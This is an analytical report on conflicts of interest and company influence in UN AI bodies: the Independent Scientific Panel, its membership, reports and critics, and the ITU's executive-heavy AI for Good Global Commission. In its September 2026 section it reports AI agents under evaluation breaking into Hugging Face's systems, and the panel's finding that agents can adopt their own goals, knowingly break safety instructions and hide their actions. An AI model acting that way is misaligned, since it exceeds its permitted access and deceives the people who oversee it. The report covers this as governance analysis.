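Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), who are affiliated with Oxford, proposed a stricter rule in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. It would have barred from the main expert committee anyone who currently works for a company or a government, or earns significant consulting fees from one. Companies would instead have had their own advisory council, with large developers, smaller firms and businesses that use AI. The council would have met the experts at least three times a year, commented on the working draft, and added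 footnotes to the report if all its members agreed.

This is similar to the role of company reviewers of the Safety Report, with an added right to footnotes. Rival companies would seldom be unanimous, so the footnotes would probably be rare. Morse and colleagues did allow company employees to take part in the drafting, since each of four working groups of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with ties to industry.

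Their test of independence also has weaknesses. It counts consulting fees but not research grants, so a professor whose laboratory is funded by Google could apparently qualify. It allows former employees, who could apply a week after leaving a company. It might also exclude scientists at government laboratories who have no stake in AI, which would hurt countries where most research is public.

Morse and colleagues would also have let a council of 40 governments change the report's wording by a two-thirds majority, which they thought would make governments take the report more seriously. This arrangement would have protected the text better from companies than from states, and a government could have used its vote to shield its own AI companies.

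### Did the submissions change the text?

Several requests match later edits. In April, the campaigners asked for continuing disclosure, and the draft included it by June. ICC and CCIA wanted the panel to rely on existing research, and CADE's summary of revision 1 describes the panel's task as "synthesising and analysing existing research". ICC also wanted to remove a reference to "model biases", and neither revision 2 nor the final text contains it.

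None of this shows that a submission caused an edit. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told governments in writing that they had based revision 2 on edits proposed by member states and on compromises between them. A diplomat may well have borrowed an idea from ICC or Access Now, but confirming that would require the government's own proposal and some indication of its source. The ideas weren't unusual either. The zero draft had the panel "synthesizing key AI research trends" before ICC and CCIA commented on it, and continuing disclosure is an obvious addition for a panel whose members serve three years.

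Governments didn't adopt the requests for an ethics committee, a ban on company employees or CCIA's "multistakeholder" label for the panel. So neither those who wanted companies kept out nor those who wanted them guaranteed a place got what they asked for.

### What the resolution leaves out

A candidate's declaration accompanies the nomination, so it reaches the UN staff who help the Secretary-General choose. The General Assembly listed factors for him to consider, including expertise, region and sex, but did not include freedom from conflicts of interest. He may reject or recommend a candidate who owns a large stake in an AI company. The EU, by contrast, bars employees of AI providers from its panel.

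The General Assembly then appoints the members. The resolution doesn't entitle governments to see the declarations first, and it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Members must keep disclosing while they serve on the panel, but the resolution doesn't specify to whom.

The resolution has no rule on recusal, so a member with a declared conflict can draft the passage it concerns, lead a working group on the subject or be elected co-chair. It sets no penalty for an incomplete declaration and no procedure for removing a member. The panel may also consult outside experts informally. The disclosure duty doesn't cover them, so a company scientist who advises the panel this way doesn't have to declare conflicts of interest.

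The resolution also lacks rules of procedure and a way to adopt them, so it doesn't specify how members approve a report or record dissent. Oweke points out that at the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including the policy on conflicts of interest.

These gaps are surprising because, as Oweke recalls, governments widely supported protecting the panel from big technology firms. They found it harder to agree on the role of states. Developing countries wanted states to have some administrative guidance over the panel and more say in nominations, while wealthy countries opposed any channel for state influence. Oweke writes that, unable to agree, governments passed a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

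This may explain why the rule on companies is so limited. An ethics committee or a plenary could have overseen company members' interests, but somebody would have had to appoint the committee, and a plenary would have given governments power over the scientists. Revision 1 had both an appointment committee and a plenary, and revision 2 had neither. Oweke negotiated for the side that wanted more state involvement, so this account may make the lack of a plenary seem a bigger problem than others would. Even without a plenary, governments could have partly closed the gap by adding a sentence requiring the panel to adopt and publish a conflict-of-interest policy before starting work.

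When the Assembly adopted the text, the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence, while the speaker for the developing countries stressed help with building their own AI capacity. The UN press account of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, doesn't report either speaker mentioning companies.

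In Oweke's reading, the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs became responsible for writing the missing rules. That gives the scientists a lot of freedom from governments, but it also leaves members to decide how to handle their own conflicts of interest. The General Assembly can revisit the panel's terms at its review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for 2027.

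## Company employees on the UN Scientific Panel since 2026

Governments required candidates for the Scientific Panel to disclose conflicts of interest but did not specify what should happen to a member who has one. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the first 40 members, four of whom work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Up to seven more have ties to other technology firms, depending on which ties count.

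### How the UN chose 40 people

The UN took applications for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to its FAQ on the panel. About one applicant in 65 got a seat. Anyone could apply with an online form and a short CV, and the UN also promised to consider governments' nominations.

Three UN bodies assessed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an independent review, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The review was hardly independent of the UN, though it may have been independent of governments. The digital office is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres runs, and it now coordinates the panel's support staff, some of whom come from the ITU and UNESCO. The ITU also had its own dealings with AI companies, as it launched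 a commission that same month with chief executives as members.

The 19 women and 21 men selected come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The FAQ explains how the UN weighed expertise, discipline, region and sex, but not what the reviewers did with candidates' declarations of interests.

Guterres's office announced the candidates' names on 4 February. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identified Joëlle Barral as a senior director for research and engineering at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. So governments could easily find out which candidates worked for AI companies before voting about a week later.

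### Two objections at the vote

The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025. Euronews (2026) reports that it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, and that the United States objected, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". The US delegate also criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

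The complaint about transparency is partly fair. The UN published its criteria and the number of applications, but not why it chose these 40 people or who nominated them. The US delegate was worried about foreign governments, but published reasons would be equally useful for understanding why employees of four American companies got a tenth of the seats.

Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine's delegate had "serious reservations" about Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and saw a potential conflict of interest. The bank is Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat AI models.

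Ukraine's objection to Neznamov has substance. He works for Sberbank, a state-controlled company that sells AI, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. He could have an interest in what the panel writes about open models, state influence over AI or dependence on American technology. But Ukraine was at war with Russia and would probably have objected to anyone close to the Russian state. Its delegate may also have exaggerated Neznamov's seniority. The UN biography describes him as Sberbank's managing director for "Human-Centric AI", not as the head of the bank.

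One could raise a similar question about the employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, companies with at least as much at stake. The resolution provided no way to answer it in any of these cases. No committee could examine Neznamov's declaration and report back. The Assembly also appears to have voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine had to either accept him or withhold its support from everyone.

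Other governments spoke about independence in general terms. The UK's delegate said that trust in the panel's independence, rigour and integrity was one of the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

### Four, seven or eleven company members

The United Nations publishes a short biography of each panel member. It mentions the private sector among the members' backgrounds but doesn't say how many come from it or which ones do. The biographies as of September 2026 support at least three different counts of private-sector members.

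| Who counts | Members this adds | Running total | Share of 40 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of large US technology firms | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) | 4 | 10% |
| People with posts at other technology firms | Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS) | 7 | 17.5% |
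| Founders whose main post is elsewhere | Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions), Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) | 11 | 27.5% |

The count of four suits a reader worried about the power of big American companies, but it is too low as a count of company members, whose employers can be of any size or nationality. Orús is chief science officer of a firm he co-founded, and Neznamov's employer competes with OpenAI in Russia. Dramé's classification is less certain. She is an AI scientist and runs CoastGIS, but it is unclear from her biography whether the firm sells AI or uses it to advise governments.

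The founders are even harder to classify. Wang created Alibaba's cloud business, but since 2023 he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. He isn't a company member, though he would have an interest to declare if he still holds Alibaba shares. Marivate and Sankowski are professors who co-founded AI companies, and their biographies don't mention whether they still own part of them. Alhanai leads research at New York University Abu Dhabi but is still a founding partner of Ghamut, which sells AI services, so she arguably has a better claim to be a company member than Dramé does.

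Company members, including those from Sony and Hugging Face, held 13% of the Advisory Body's seats. On a comparable count, they hold six or seven of the Scientific Panel's 40 seats (15% to 17.5%), so industry's share has probably risen slightly. The panel's 10% figure is not comparable with the Advisory Body's 13%, so it does not show that industry's share fell.

The panel's company members are mostly researchers, whereas most of those on the Advisory Body were senior executives and one was a co-chair. Savarese is Salesforce's chief scientist, however, and Barral is fairly senior at Google DeepMind. None of the panel's company members works for OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon. At their first meeting on 3 March, the panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, neither of them a company executive, as co-chairs.

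Even a count of eleven could miss some commercial ties. Leslie Teo, who leads the development of a language model at the publicly backed AI Singapore, serves "on multiple boards", none of which his biography names. Lior Rokach's biography mentions his "entrepreneurial impact" but no company, and Haitao Song's lists no employer. Marivate holds a university chair named after the South African bank Absa. These may all be harmless, but confirming that would take a declaration of interests rather than a 40-word biography.

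### Four US companies, no US nationals

The limit of two members per nationality didn't restrict American companies. Tadesse sits on the panel as an Ethiopian, Barral as a French national, Nickel as a German and Savarese as an Italian. The two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are university professors.

Tadesse runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya and knows about using AI in places that most frontier developers neglect. He adds to the number of panel members from Africa and to the number who work for American companies, which is a good reason to consider regional balance separately from sector balance. A government that wanted more African members might have preferred one who didn't work for Microsoft.

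The panel's first report, a preliminary one that the United Nations published on 1 July 2026, lists each member's name and country but not their employer. Readers have to visit the UN's website to find out that Nickel, who is listed as being from Germany, works for Meta. The Safety Report's organisers ask for little disclosure, but they do print affiliations.

The list also doesn't show which members worked on which sections. Savarese specialises in AI agents, which Salesforce sells, and the preliminary report has a section on why agents are hard to govern. He may have written most of it or had nothing to do with it. If he did help, readers would want to know whether someone without a stake in agents also worked on it.

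### What the members promised

The members serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being on its staff. In the only paragraph on scientific independence in its preliminary report, the panel says each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from "any Government or other source". An employer is presumably an "other source", so Nickel would not be allowed to take instructions from Meta on what to write.

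The promise not to take instructions makes the personal-capacity rule somewhat firmer than it was on the Advisory Body, whose terms included no such promise. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply to the members. But an employer can influence a member without giving instructions. Nickel, for example, can know what would help or hurt Meta without being told. The paragraph doesn't mention declarations of interests, although the resolution requires them.

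When Guterres launched the preliminary report, he called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). "Fully" is hard to defend, because at least six of the panel's members draw a salary from, or help run, companies in the field it assesses.

The workload may favour people from large companies and rich universities, which can spare a senior scientist more easily than a small charity can. In the three months after their first meeting, the unpaid members held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings by video, or over four a week, though not everyone will have attended every meeting.

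### A "broad consensus"

The panel's disclaimer closely follows the Advisory Body's. It repeats the odd phrase about members' "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", a slip that was evidently copied unnoticed. The "majority consensus" of 2024 has become a "broad consensus", and members still don't have to endorse every point.

"Broad consensus" is less contradictory than "majority consensus", but not much more informative. The preliminary report doesn't explain how members settled disagreements, and it has no annex for dissent. Readers can't tell whether Barral or Savarese objected to a passage about the concentration of power in AI, or whether the other members overruled them.

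This matters more on the Scientific Panel than it did on the Advisory Body. The Secretary-General asked the Advisory Body for recommendations, and a group can reasonably compromise on those. The Scientific Panel has to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, and its 40 members, who come from computer science, philosophy, physics, medicine and journalism, are bound to disagree about a good deal.

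### What the panel wrote about AI companies

The members were critical of the industry, writing that without standard, independent testing of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, assurance that AI is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

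They also described how few companies control the technology. ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, as does TSMC for making those chips and Nvidia for designing AI chips. In both cloud computing and access to large models, the three largest providers have over 60% of the market. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world.

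The panel warned that this concentration could let firms overcharge customers, could shift income from workers to capital owners, and could lead to regulatory capture. In the executive summary, members wrote that the concentration "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba are plausible targets of these passages, and each employs a member or has a former executive on the panel.

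A panel controlled by the companies would probably not have written this. But the warnings do the companies little harm, because the panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The Advisory Body chose not to recommend antitrust measures, but the panel could not have recommended them even if all 40 members had wanted to. The panel's company members also have different interests. Multiverse Computing and Sberbank might welcome government action that weakens the American giants.

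The panel comes closest to proposing a remedy for concentration when it remarks that building advanced AI may take coalitions of countries, and that financing such as the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help". Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* found this inadequate because a country can pay for its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This objection to the fund is sound, but the article treats a passing remark as the panel's plan.

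In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticised the panel for defining AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. He compared this definition with earlier ones by the OECD and the EU and saw a steady drift away from human responsibility. Such a definition could suit a company that wants to blame its product for a harm, but Salvaggio attributed the wording to an attempt at neutrality, not to the company members. He also quoted with approval a passage in which the panel traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions". Elsewhere, the panel's members acknowledged how much private firms decide, so they did not omit human responsibility entirely.

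### Whose evidence the panel used

The panel relied heavily on what companies publish about themselves. A two-page box on hacking by AI models describes how one model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and draws on Anthropic's accounts of its own model, Mythos. The box also uses evidence from Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's figures are more persuasive than Anthropic's accounts because Mozilla had to fix the bugs and wasn't selling the model.

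Nobody on the panel works for Anthropic. Excluding company members would not stop developers' evidence from reaching governments through the panel, because the panel can use a developer's evidence whether or not that developer has a seat, much as the Safety Report included OpenAI's test results.

One example in the health chapter involves a member's employer. The panel wrote that an AI health assistant in a "national digital health application" had diagnosed 93% of cases correctly in a first assessment of patients, compared with 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". It didn't name the product or the country, but it cited an article in the trade magazine *Scientific Computing World* about a GigaChat-based assistant from Sber's health business. Sber is the brand name of Sberbank, where Neznamov works.

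The word "foreign" is odd in a UN document, because no product is foreign to every country. It suggests that the sentence came from a Russian account of the product and that nobody adapted it. Neznamov could have supplied that account, but so could another panel member or one of the UN staff who helped with drafting, and nothing published identifies who did. Either way, the panel should have named the product's developer so that readers could judge the flattering comparison with a competitor.

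The panel also uses its members' work elsewhere, usually openly. It adapted a diagram of how language models produce false statements from an article co-written by panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. It also cited papers by Anna Korhonen on languages, Sonia Livingstone on children and Bilal Mateen on a medical system in Kenya. This is normal, since experts on a subject tend to have written about it. However, a company could gain customers from a citation in a UN report, whereas a professor gains some prestige.

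A box on open-source AI names Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sber's GigaChat, all from companies with past or present ties to a panel member. It also names DeepSeek, Mistral, Falcon and YandexGPT, whose makers have no obvious connection to the panel. In the same box, the members praise open models for spreading innovation, which Meta would like, but also warn that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release, a point Meta would probably not welcome.

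### Donors and staff

On its last page, the preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind, without which the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The resolution encouraged companies to contribute, but no AI company is on the list, which suggests that none had done so by July.

The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The page doesn't give amounts, separate money from help in kind, or mention any conditions, so it meets the resolution's requirement that contributions be public only in the most basic sense. It is slightly absurd that readers can learn from the preliminary report who contributed to the panel but not who employs its members.

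The same page lists the staff, none of them under a company. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, and two of its employees handle fundraising and logistics. Nine officials from UN agencies and departments served as rapporteurs, and three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. The drafters answer to the panel on content and to their university on administration, which gives panel members some protection from the UN's policy views.

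The digital office's role is also awkward because, according to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give it the job of supporting the panel and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Staff from the ITU and UNESCO take part, but the digital office still coordinates them.

### The critique of July 2026

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of the panel's independence so far. They found no declarations of members' interests and no amounts or conditions for donations. They wrote that this "is not evidence of capture", but that it is why the panel should publish details about each member. They also found it ironic that the panel warns about the power of rich countries and technology firms while three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth pay for its work.

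They accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed" consensus instead of competing views. That criticism is right about the members' own disagreements but a little harsh about how the panel treated other people's research. Its chapter on the economy, for instance, includes forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. The panel also listed subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and biological weapons.

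Tucker and colleagues also objected that the panel called developers' self-assessment a weakness and then relied on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly AI agents are becoming able to do longer tasks. The box on hacking would have been a better example, because much of the evidence they cite comes from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, which don't sell models. The panel did what they ask for in one footnote, where it noted that the figure for ChatGPT's users came from OpenAI and that no provider publishes comparable totals.

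Their last main complaint was that the panel gave a lot of space to frontier models and catastrophic risks and less to the everyday harms of existing systems, a balance that matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. They didn't doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted to know how the panel had ranked its topics. The members they had in mind are presumably academics such as Bengio, so the panel's priorities could be skewed even if it had no company employees.

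They proposed five remedies and divided them between the panel and the governments and officials behind it.

| Remedy | Who should act | What it might reveal about company members |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method for weighing evidence, ranking topics and deciding when members disagree | The panel | Whether developers' own figures get extra scrutiny |
| Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, evidence received and replies to experts | The panel | Whether a company's argument led to an edit |
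| Print competing views and state how confident the panel is in each | The panel | Which findings divided the members |
| Publish members' interests and the terms of donations; create a standing committee on conflicts, recusal rules and balanced author teams | Governments and the UN Secretariat | Who has a stake in a chapter and who may draft it |
| Pool or ring-fence the funding and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | Governments and the UN Secretariat | Very little, since it protects against donors and UN officials |

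The fourth remedy would do the most about company members, and part of it can happen without governments because nothing in the resolution stops the 40 members from publishing their own declarations. The four who work for large US companies could start by disclosing whether they own shares in their employers.

Disclosure has some risks. Declarations contain personal data, which was the European Commission's reason for withholding those of its 2018 group, and publishing them might put off good candidates. Detailed meeting records could be risky for members from countries where the government punishes dissent, and might make company scientists less willing to contradict their employers. Summaries without names would avoid most of the problems with meeting records. A published list of jobs, shareholdings and research grants seems less likely to harm anyone.

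The critics disclosed ties of their own. Virginia Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body, which had recommended creating the panel. The critics' laboratory has grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, the panel's only private donor. None of these ties gives them an obvious reason to attack the panel, and some might have encouraged them to soften their criticism.

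### What the UN has said in reply

The UN doesn't appear to have answered the critique point by point. It had set out its general position in the FAQ by late June, saying that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity, that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and that the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

Unlike at the IPCC or the OECD, diplomats cannot water down what the panel writes about a country or its companies. This is a strength, but it also leaves the panel more open to company influence, because nobody outside the panel checks the text before publication. If company members slanted a chapter, only the other members could stop them.

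Neither the FAQ nor the preliminary report identifies who reads members' declarations of interest or what a member with a conflict may still do after disclosing it. Neither mentions rules of procedure, a published declaration or a recusal. The panel may have adopted rules privately, and the co-chairs may have asked members to stay out of certain discussions. If so, they haven't publicized a practice that would make the panel more credible.

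### September 2026: a brief about OpenAI

The lack of a recusal rule became more pressing when the panel focused on a single company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel's first thematic brief was about this break-in, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The members concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. They considered it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Although the panel is non-prescriptive, they suggested that countries may have to treat AI safety as part of their shared security rather than leave it to companies alone.

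Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, have employees on the panel, as does Microsoft, one of OpenAI's biggest investors. OpenAI has none. Employees of its competitors might gain from a harsh verdict on OpenAI, while a Microsoft employee might gain from a mild one. All of them might prefer to blame one company's security rather than the training methods that the whole industry uses. The members blamed the training methods, so they rejected the narrower explanation if anyone argued for it. The UN's announcement repeats that the findings needed no UN approval, but it doesn't mention whether the members from Google, Meta or Microsoft helped to write the brief.

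Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The brief on OpenAI was critical, so there is little sign that these ties softened it. Counting the members employed by AI companies would not have uncovered these ties, because they involve money from the companies' backers rather than jobs at the companies.

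## The ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, with chief executives as members

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, announced its AI for Good Global Commission on 2 July 2026. Unlike the Scientific Panel, which assesses research and may not prescribe policy, the commission brings heads of state and chief executives together to call for action on AI and arrange projects. People from business hold about six in ten of the seats, and one of them is a co-chair.

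The ITU is more used to having industry members than most UN agencies. Besides 194 countries, its members include over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

### The broadband model

The commission's co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the co-founder and chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* reports that they will serve "an initial term" but doesn't give the term's length. The ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is the permanent vice-chair. She has since won a second term as Secretary-General, the ITU announced.

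The ITU modelled the commission on the Broadband Commission, which it founded with UNESCO in 2010 to promote internet access. The Broadband Commission's *Commissioners* page shows that it also paired Kagame with a businessman, the founder of the Mexican conglomerate Grupo Carso. At the AI commission's launch, Kagame argued that the earlier body "actually delivered results" because more people got online on every continent, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a report from Kigali's *New Times*.

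This is weak evidence, because networks would have grown a good deal without any commission. Tech Policy Press' *Another Commission for Global AI Governance* notes that the Broadband Commission has not met its target of getting everyone online, and that only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. The bigger problem with the comparison is that governments also have to decide what AI companies must not do. A broadband commission could get a long way by encouraging telecoms companies and the public, because they want to sell connections and the public mostly wants to have them.

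The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* page lists three focus areas. "AI Access" covers infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries. Under "AI Impact", members are to pick global problems that AI could help with and secure public and private commitments to speed up solutions. "AI Trust" involves examining "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" to make AI development responsible, so company executives will be discussing how much governments should intervene in their own companies.

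The AI for Good Global Commission's *Strategic Overview* is an undated outline, written in the future tense, that presumably predates the launch. Its broader agenda included four topics that are missing from the web page: the limitations of large language models, the effects of concentrated computing power and data, the influence of generative AI on young people's judgement, and lessons from policies on social media platforms. The page is short, and "AI Trust" may cover all four, but executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have a lot to lose from a serious discussion of concentration, which the Scientific Panel had warned about the day before the launch.

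### Twenty-seven seats out of 44

Salesforce's launch announcement, *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026), lists 44 founding members, of whom 27 (61%) hold posts at companies or investment firms.

| Type of firm | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, software and cloud services | Marc Benioff (Salesforce), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Jack Clark (Anthropic), Aidan Gomez (Cohere), will.i.am (FYI.AI), James Manyika (Google and Alphabet), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Ren Ito (Sakana AI) | 8 |
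| Chips | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm) | 2 |
| Telecoms and network equipment | Sunil Bharti Mittal (Bharti), Ralph Mupita (MTN), Christel Heydemann (Orange), Mukesh Ambani (Reliance), Margherita Della Valle (Vodafone), Xu Ziyang (ZTE) | 6 |
| Investment | Lu Zhang (Fusion Fund), Chamath Palihapitiya (Social Capital) | 2 |
| Other | Julie Sweet (Accenture), Denis Machuel (Adecco), Lakshmi Mittal (ArcelorMittal), Cécile Béliot (Bel), Vishal Talwar (FedEx), Anthony Tan (Grab), David Schwimmer (LSEG), Albert Bourla (Pfizer), André Hoffmann (Roche) | 9 |

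Eight of the other members come from governments and six from intergovernmental organisations such as the World Trade Organization and the African Union. The remaining three are harder to classify. Vivek Badrinath heads GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and counting him as a business member would bring the business total to 28. Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team and advises the IKEA Foundation. Father Eric Salobir is president of the Human Technology Foundation and an expert to the Holy See.

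The ten members in the first two rows work for firms that make AI or the chips it runs on. They hold 23% of the seats, compared with 13% for company members on the Advisory Body and at most 17.5% on the Scientific Panel. The count could be higher, since Accenture, for example, sells AI consulting. The gap is fairly small for a body known for its chief executives. The commission stands out more for its other 17 business members, whose firms mainly use AI, invest in it or run the networks that carry it.

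These 17 don't necessarily agree with the developers. A drug company or a steelmaker buys AI, and would presumably want low prices and a supplier who is liable when the AI fails. But the telecoms companies and the investors would mostly profit if AI spread quickly, and the commission is there to encourage faster deployment.

The eight governments with officials on the commission are Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo. Estonia is the only EU country, and the United States and China, where most leading developers are based, have no official on the commission. The executives will therefore serve mostly alongside officials from governments that want their investment and have little power to regulate them. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has a seat, and ZTE is the only company from mainland China.

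A day before the announcement, Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported that a Saudi policymaker would be a member. The founding list has no one from Saudi Arabia, and no explanation is public. On what seems to be a later version of its web page, the commission says new commissioners are "set to join" but doesn't name them or their sectors. Unless some have joined without an announcement, business still has 61% of the seats.

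### Members by office

The ITU has not published how it chose the members, who include the president of Iceland. There seems to have been no open call like the Scientific Panel's.

| | AI for Good Global Commission | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | Not stated | The Secretary-General recommended them and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Whom members speak for | Not stated; the list gives each person's office | Themselves |
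| Task | Call for action and secure commitments | Assess research |
| Main product | "Calls to action" | An annual report |
| Declaration of interests | No public rule | Required, but not published |
| Meetings | One a year | Several a week in its first months |

The UN picks scientists for the Scientific Panel for their knowledge, while chief executives are useful to the commission because of the resources they control. Smith can commit Microsoft to a training programme in Namibia, but Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Microsoft researcher on the panel, probably can't. Asking Smith to set Microsoft's interests aside would make little sense when the commission is also asking for the company's money.

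This arrangement is somewhat open about members' corporate ties. When Manyika co-chaired the Advisory Body, readers had to guess how far his job at Google affected his views. The commission's web page *Commissioner — James Manyika* puts his Google title directly under his name and describes his work advancing the company's "most ambitious innovations", so readers can see that he isn't a neutral expert. The EU's 2018 group took much the same approach by giving companies seats as organisations.

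But a member's office doesn't reveal all of their interests. Zhang and Palihapitiya are investors, so their interests depend on which companies they have put money into, and the list doesn't show that. It also doesn't show that Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, so those three companies' seats are less separate than they look. Manyika's profile has no statement of interests. A short declaration from each member would fill these gaps without implying that anyone was impartial.

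Salesforce, Google and Microsoft have people on both the commission and the UN's Scientific Panel. Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist, sits on the panel, which assesses AI, while Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive, co-chairs the commission, which promotes the use of AI. The commission plans to "complement" the panel and to draw on scientific research. If the panel finds that AI agents are hard to control, Benioff, whose company sells them, will help decide how the commission interprets that finding.

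### No published rules

The *Strategic Overview* is the closest thing to terms of reference that the commission has made public. It describes the commission's purpose and leadership and states that the ITU will provide the secretariat. It does not cover how members join or leave, what they must disclose, when they should step aside, who pays for the work or how they make decisions.

The commission's decision rule could matter a great deal. The 27 business members could win a simple majority vote without any government's support, which industry could not do on the EU's 2018 group. Under consensus, any one of them could block a text. The commission describes its calls to action as statements of "shared priorities", so consensus seems more likely, and it would probably produce texts mild enough for every member to accept. A rule requiring majorities among both business and government members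 would limit the business members' ability to pass texts alone, but they could still block texts as a group.

The commission's funding is just as unclear. No public information shows that a company has paid for its work, and none rules it out. By contrast, company donations to the Scientific Panel must be made public. Salesforce published the commission's launch announcement on its own website and ended it with a paragraph on how the company helps organisations become "agentic enterprises". Companies routinely add such paragraphs to their press releases, but this one looks strange under a list of presidents and UN agency heads.

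### Builders, governments and who is missing

Kagame made the main argument for the commission at its launch, saying that "neither public sector nor private sector alone" could deliver what people expect from AI, according to allAfrica. Bogdan-Martin likewise argued in the announcement that no organisation alone can make AI serve everyone. Benioff told Axios that the commission would connect "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities".

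The argument is strongest on access. About 2.2 billion people are offline, and Togo's government can't connect those in Togo without companies that build and run networks. Axios also thought the commission might have the most success with access, but doubted that it could agree on concrete goals when governments are so far apart on regulation. The argument is weaker on trust. Governments need to hear from developers before regulating them, but they can do that by asking for evidence or for comments on a draft, as the Safety Report does, without having developers co-write the advice.

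Benioff's phrase about people who "represent communities" was also an overstatement. More than 45 organisations and experts complained about the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" in the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published on 9 July, the day after the first meeting. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and David Kaye, who had earlier criticised the Advisory Body.

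The complaint is fair. Salobir's foundation might count as civil society, but no member is listed with a university affiliation. Manyika, a Google executive, is one of the commission's closer links to academia through his fellowships at Stanford and Oxford.

The letter's main argument against the ITU was based on the agency's two decades of defending the "multistakeholder" model of internet governance. Benioff had called for "multistakeholder dialogue" at the launch, and the commission describes itself as multistakeholder, though most of its members come from business or government.

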